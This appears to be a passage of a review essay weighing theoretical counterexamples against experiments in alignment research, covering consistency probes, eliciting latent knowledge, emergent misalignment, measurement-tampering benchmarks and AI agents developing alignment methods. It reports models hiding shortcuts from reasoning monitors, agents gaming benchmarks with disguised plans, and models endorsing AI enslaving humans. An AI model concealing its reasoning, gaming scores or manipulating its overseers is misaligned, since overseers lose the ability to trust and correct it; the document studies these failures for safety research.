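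The tests showed that the bad probes turn up in practice, and the proof kept a defender of CCS from blaming the odd prompts while still claiming that consistency picks out truth. The proof takes one line of algebra and could have been written down the day the original paper appeared, but it took a year to reach print. The time one round of checking takes can therefore be a misleading guide to how soon a mistake is caught.

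### A failure that experimenters found by accident

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming examples in which an assistant supplies insecure code without telling the user that it is insecure. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The effect went away when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

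They found this by accident. In hindsight, the result is easy to describe in a breaker's terms. The training examples fit a model that only writes insecure code and a model that is generally willing to harm its users equally well, so the examples alone do not determine which one training will produce.

But a breaker who had thought of this beforehand would still have had two stories and no way to choose between them. The breaker would also have needed a reason to look, since ARC's game starts from proposals for aligning very capable systems and nobody had proposed training on insecure code as an alignment method. The experiment showed which story was right for this model, and the version with the security class suggested that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

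Something similar happened with debate. When people debated physics problems, a debater could easily hide a flaw, and nothing in the existing theorem had indicated this. In both cases, researchers learned from trying a system on tasks and reading the output.

### A prediction about concealment

Theorists have long warned that feedback can teach a system to hide a fault instead of removing it. In Wentworth's example, a software executive pays for fewer error messages and gets programs that stop reporting errors. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski extends his point about wireheading to all feedback, because a system that has learned how people judge it can win their approval as well as one that has learned what they meant to teach. He adds that there is already evidence of this in some cases.

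Demski also discusses an attempted repair by Everitt and colleagues, who proposed letting people judge hypothetical situations as well as the present one. People could then give a low rating to a situation in which the AI tampers with its reward, which ordinary reward training never allows. The breaker objects that the AI might manipulate the people who judge the hypothetical situations.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's developers accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

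This is a clear but limited success for the theorists. They correctly predicted the direction of the effect years earlier, without running a model, but not its size or how capable a model had to be before it appeared. The figures also don't show whether the model was hiding its shortcuts deliberately or had learned to leave out certain kinds of sentence. Either is almost equally bad for anyone who relies on the written reasoning to catch bad behaviour.

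Chen and colleagues found these attempts by having AI monitors read the full record of each run, including the agents' written reasoning. If the theorists are right, training agents not to write down such plans could teach them to leave the plans out of their written reasoning. The monitors would then report fewer attempts whether or not the agents were making fewer. Experimenters would want another way to detect broken rules, such as checking the code.

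### Probes on models that give wrong answers on purpose

The human simulator is the best-known counterexample in ELK, and researchers have since built small situations in which something like it could appear. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, which gave 96 models. Each model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and makes a systematic mistake when it contains "Bob". In the addition questions, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, as in 32 + 45 = 87.

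The researchers trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. As in the SmartVault, Alice's questions can't be used to distinguish a probe that tracks the truth from one that tracks what the model is about to say, because the two give different answers only when Bob appears.

Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe trained to copy Bob scored 0.53 against the truth, and a probe trained with correct labels on Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, which recovers about 75% of the gap. It recovered 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions.

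They also tried a simple form of mechanistic anomaly detection, which ARC has mostly put on hold. The detector learned what the probes' outputs usually look like on Alice's easy questions and flagged outputs far from that. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95. It did worse on the sets where Bob and Alice behaved alike, which suggests it was responding to the wrong answers and not just to the name.

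The feared failure did occur, but it depended on which of the network's successive layers the researchers probed. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to say instead. The researchers recommend choosing the earliest layer that gives a strong signal. Varied wording also made the probes less reliable. For one model, using ten or more differently phrased templates instead of one cut the average share of the gap recovered across all methods from 63% to 41%.

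CCS did better here than the proof might suggest. Trained on Alice's easy questions, it recovered 54% of the gap and seldom followed the model's false answers. When the researchers gave it every question, including Bob's hard ones, the share recovered fell to 15%. That was a surprise, because the main attraction of a method that needs no labels was that it could learn from questions nobody can label. The result is also consistent with the theorem, under which the loss doesn't favour truth but something else in the training could.

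### The SmartVault as a Python program

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns ARC's diamond story into short Python programs. A list called the vault starts with a diamond in it. A protector and a robber each run a few commands, and three measurements then check the vault's shine, hardness and printed contents. In one program, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and other commands rig the vault to report a bright shine and print the word "Diamond", so all three measurements pass.

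The researchers can check the list directly, so they know which successes are real. The detector receives the code and measurements for 5,000 trusted programs with no tampering and 20,000 untrusted ones, a tenth of which are faked successes. It has to rank real successes above fakes. Roger and colleagues made three other datasets in the same form, including one of stories about an AI that must reach a profit target and may deceive its auditor, and one of programs that pass their tests but may still be wrong.

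| Dataset | How the detection methods did |
|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about a profit target | The best method, which looks for signs of tampering, helped but was far from perfect |
| Edited texts | The same method beat the baselines but fell well short of a detector trained on the truth |
| Programs and their tests | No method closed much of the gap, and the simple baselines did better than the special methods |

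For the diamond programs, the paper's text and its summary of results give inconsistent accounts of how close the methods came to a detector trained on the truth. On the stories, some probes fitted to trusted examples did worse than guessing, ranking faked successes above real ones. An alignment theorist could fairly cite this as the predicted failure, but the diamond results are evidence against expecting every detector to fail.

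Later results are mixed but not bleak. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained with limited supervision generalise reasonably well and called them a promising approach to ELK. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) precisely define honesty and the difference between what people can observe and what stays hidden from them. They show that, under certain circumstances, correct feedback during training gives an agent an incentive to answer honestly. In the SmartVault, however, people can't give correct feedback about a theft they can't see.

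### Why good results do not refute a worst-case counterexample

ARC's breaker claimed that training produces the human simulator in some plausible world, so a probe that works in a different world does not contradict the claim. Demski says he would still worry about manipulated feedback in highly capable systems "even if nothing similar had ever been observed".

The experiments differ importantly from ARC's story, in which the predictor has grown so complicated that translating its knowledge is more complicated than imitating a person. In the quirky models, a simple formula could recover the truth, and the false answers came from light fine-tuning of a model that already had the knowledge. When Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network instead of adding a small set of changes, the best probe recovered 69% of the gap, down from 76%, on the models where they tried both.

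The questions were also ones that people can answer. Mallen and colleagues count the hardest quarter of each question set as hard. The counterexample is about questions that human experts can't answer, which Mallen and colleagues note they couldn't use because nobody could then have scored the probes. Farquhar and colleagues add that nobody has a well-defined procedure for establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what people think it knows.

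If a probe had tracked the truth in all 96 models, and the models were independent samples, a statistician could be 95% confident that the failure rate among models of this kind was below about 3%, since 0.97⁹⁶ is about 5%. But the real models were not independent, because they came from eight base models, and the bound would not apply to a system far more capable than any of them.

The tests are still useful to a developer who chooses schemes by their odds, as Wasil recommends, because the results should raise that developer's estimate of how likely probes are to work. Mallen and colleagues also found that the probes recovered more of the gap as the base models became more capable, within the range they tried. Training ought to be more likely to produce the human simulator once models know things that people can't check, so that trend could reverse, but nobody has seen it do so. Undermining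 the counterexample itself would take an argument that its world is impossible, like the one that ruled out Christiano's story about an AI that simulates every atom.

They also point out that a method for reading a model's knowledge can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the model or its human graders, as long as it makes different mistakes. For the same reason, a new kind of critic is worth having after the old ones have stopped finding anything.

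### Ideas with and without experimental feedback

The Anthropic study also compared human researchers with its AI agents on alignment failures that already have benchmarks, such as deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). The two groups got very different amounts of feedback, so the comparison shows how much difference feedback can make, though it doesn't test theory.

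Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who each had at least a year of technical work in AI safety and a paper on one of the failures studied. Each had up to eight hours to write down a training method. They produced 30 methods covering seven of the ten failures. The team implemented each method faithfully and trained three copies of the model with it, but the researchers never saw a score and had no chance to revise.

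Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, got a score, and shared the result with the other agents before trying again. They tested about 150 methods per failure. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, which they passed after 6.4 hours on average.

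| | Human researchers | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to 8 hours each | Up to 48 hours for each of five agents |
| Proposals | 30 ideas across seven failures | About 150 scored methods per failure |
| Scores seen before the final version | None | One after every attempt |
| Cost per hour | $150 | About $4, not counting the computer time for training |

The scoring rule made feedback especially valuable. The score is the geometric mean of a method's gains on several benchmarks, so a method that closes 50% of the gap on one benchmark and 40% on another still scores zero if it closes none of the gap on a third. A researcher who saw that result might improve the method on the third benchmark in an afternoon. The rules also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed that check and scored above zero.

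The agents' result is also somewhat inflated, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because it is the best of about 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had noise with a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner would look about 8 points better than it was. They therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison between people and AI.

Thirty of the agents' runs started from a human researcher's idea and thirty did not, with the same feedback for both, and the two groups performed about equally well. The runs given human ideas might have done worse if the humans had lost because their ideas were bad, or better if the humans had ideas that the agents could not find alone. The result fits the simpler explanation that repeated testing mattered more than the starting point, although all the agents had also read the same literature.

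The study weakens the argument that theoretical checks are faster than experiments. Christiano and Xu valued counterexamples partly because finding one takes a day or two, while building and testing a strategy takes much longer. With a good benchmark, five agents working for 48 hours on 150 methods spend at most about 1.6 agent-hours on each. Where a failure is measurable, an experiment can now be faster than a person's theoretical check.

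This advantage depends on the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues found that improving a model on only one benchmark did not improve it on others. They flagged 39 of the agents' methods (2.4%) as cheating, mostly for rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score. They chose these ten failures because benchmarks for them exist, and contrast them with problems that are hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge. They warn that the agents have nothing to improve against when a failure is new or too rare for anyone to have written a test.

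### Time, cost and errors side by side

The cases in the table below are not a random sample, so they can't give an error rate for theory or for experiment. Researchers publish surprises, and a case in which a proof and a test agreed would probably not be well known enough to appear here. The table probably also leaves out more false alarms from theory than flaws missed by experiments. People seldom build a scheme that a breaker has rejected on paper, so a false alarm can go unnoticed indefinitely, whereas a flaw that an experiment misses tends to come out eventually because people go on to use the method.

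| Check | Round time | Cost | Errors found | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CCS experiments | First published in December 2022 | Six models, about 180,000 examples, no labels | False answers from a misled model | That any yes-no feature fits the loss |
| Written criticism of CCS | From the same month to about five months later | Reading and small tests | Several truth-like features, and little benefit from consistency | How general the problem was |
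| Proof about CCS | Published a year later | One line of algebra for the main theorem | The loss cannot identify knowledge | Which feature training would pick |
| Tests with random words and Alice | Published with the proof | Three models and 50 runs per method | Probes that followed irrelevant words or a character's opinion | Whether later methods share the fault |
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | One fine-tuning run per model | About 6,000 examples | Broad misalignment from narrow training | Whether the same would happen in much more capable models |
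| Breakers' stories about concealment | A day or two per story, by Xu's estimate | Thinking time | That feedback cannot rule out a system that manipulates it | How often it happens |
| Monitoring the AI agents for cheating | After each run | AI models reading every record | 39 attempts to cheat, eight of them disguised plans | Any plan that an agent did not write down |
| Quirky models | Two years after the ELK report | 96 fine-tuned models | Probes on later layers that copied false answers | Questions beyond human understanding |
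| Measurement-tampering benchmarks | About 20 months after the ELK report | Four datasets and models of up to 7 billion settings | Probes that preferred faked successes | Tampering that a model invents for itself |
| Human ideas without feedback | Up to eight hours per researcher | $150 an hour | None, because the researchers saw no scores | Methods that failed a benchmark or damaged the model's abilities |
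| AI agents with feedback | At most about 1.6 agent-hours per method | About $4 an hour plus computer time | Methods that failed a benchmark or damaged the model's abilities | Failures that have no benchmark |
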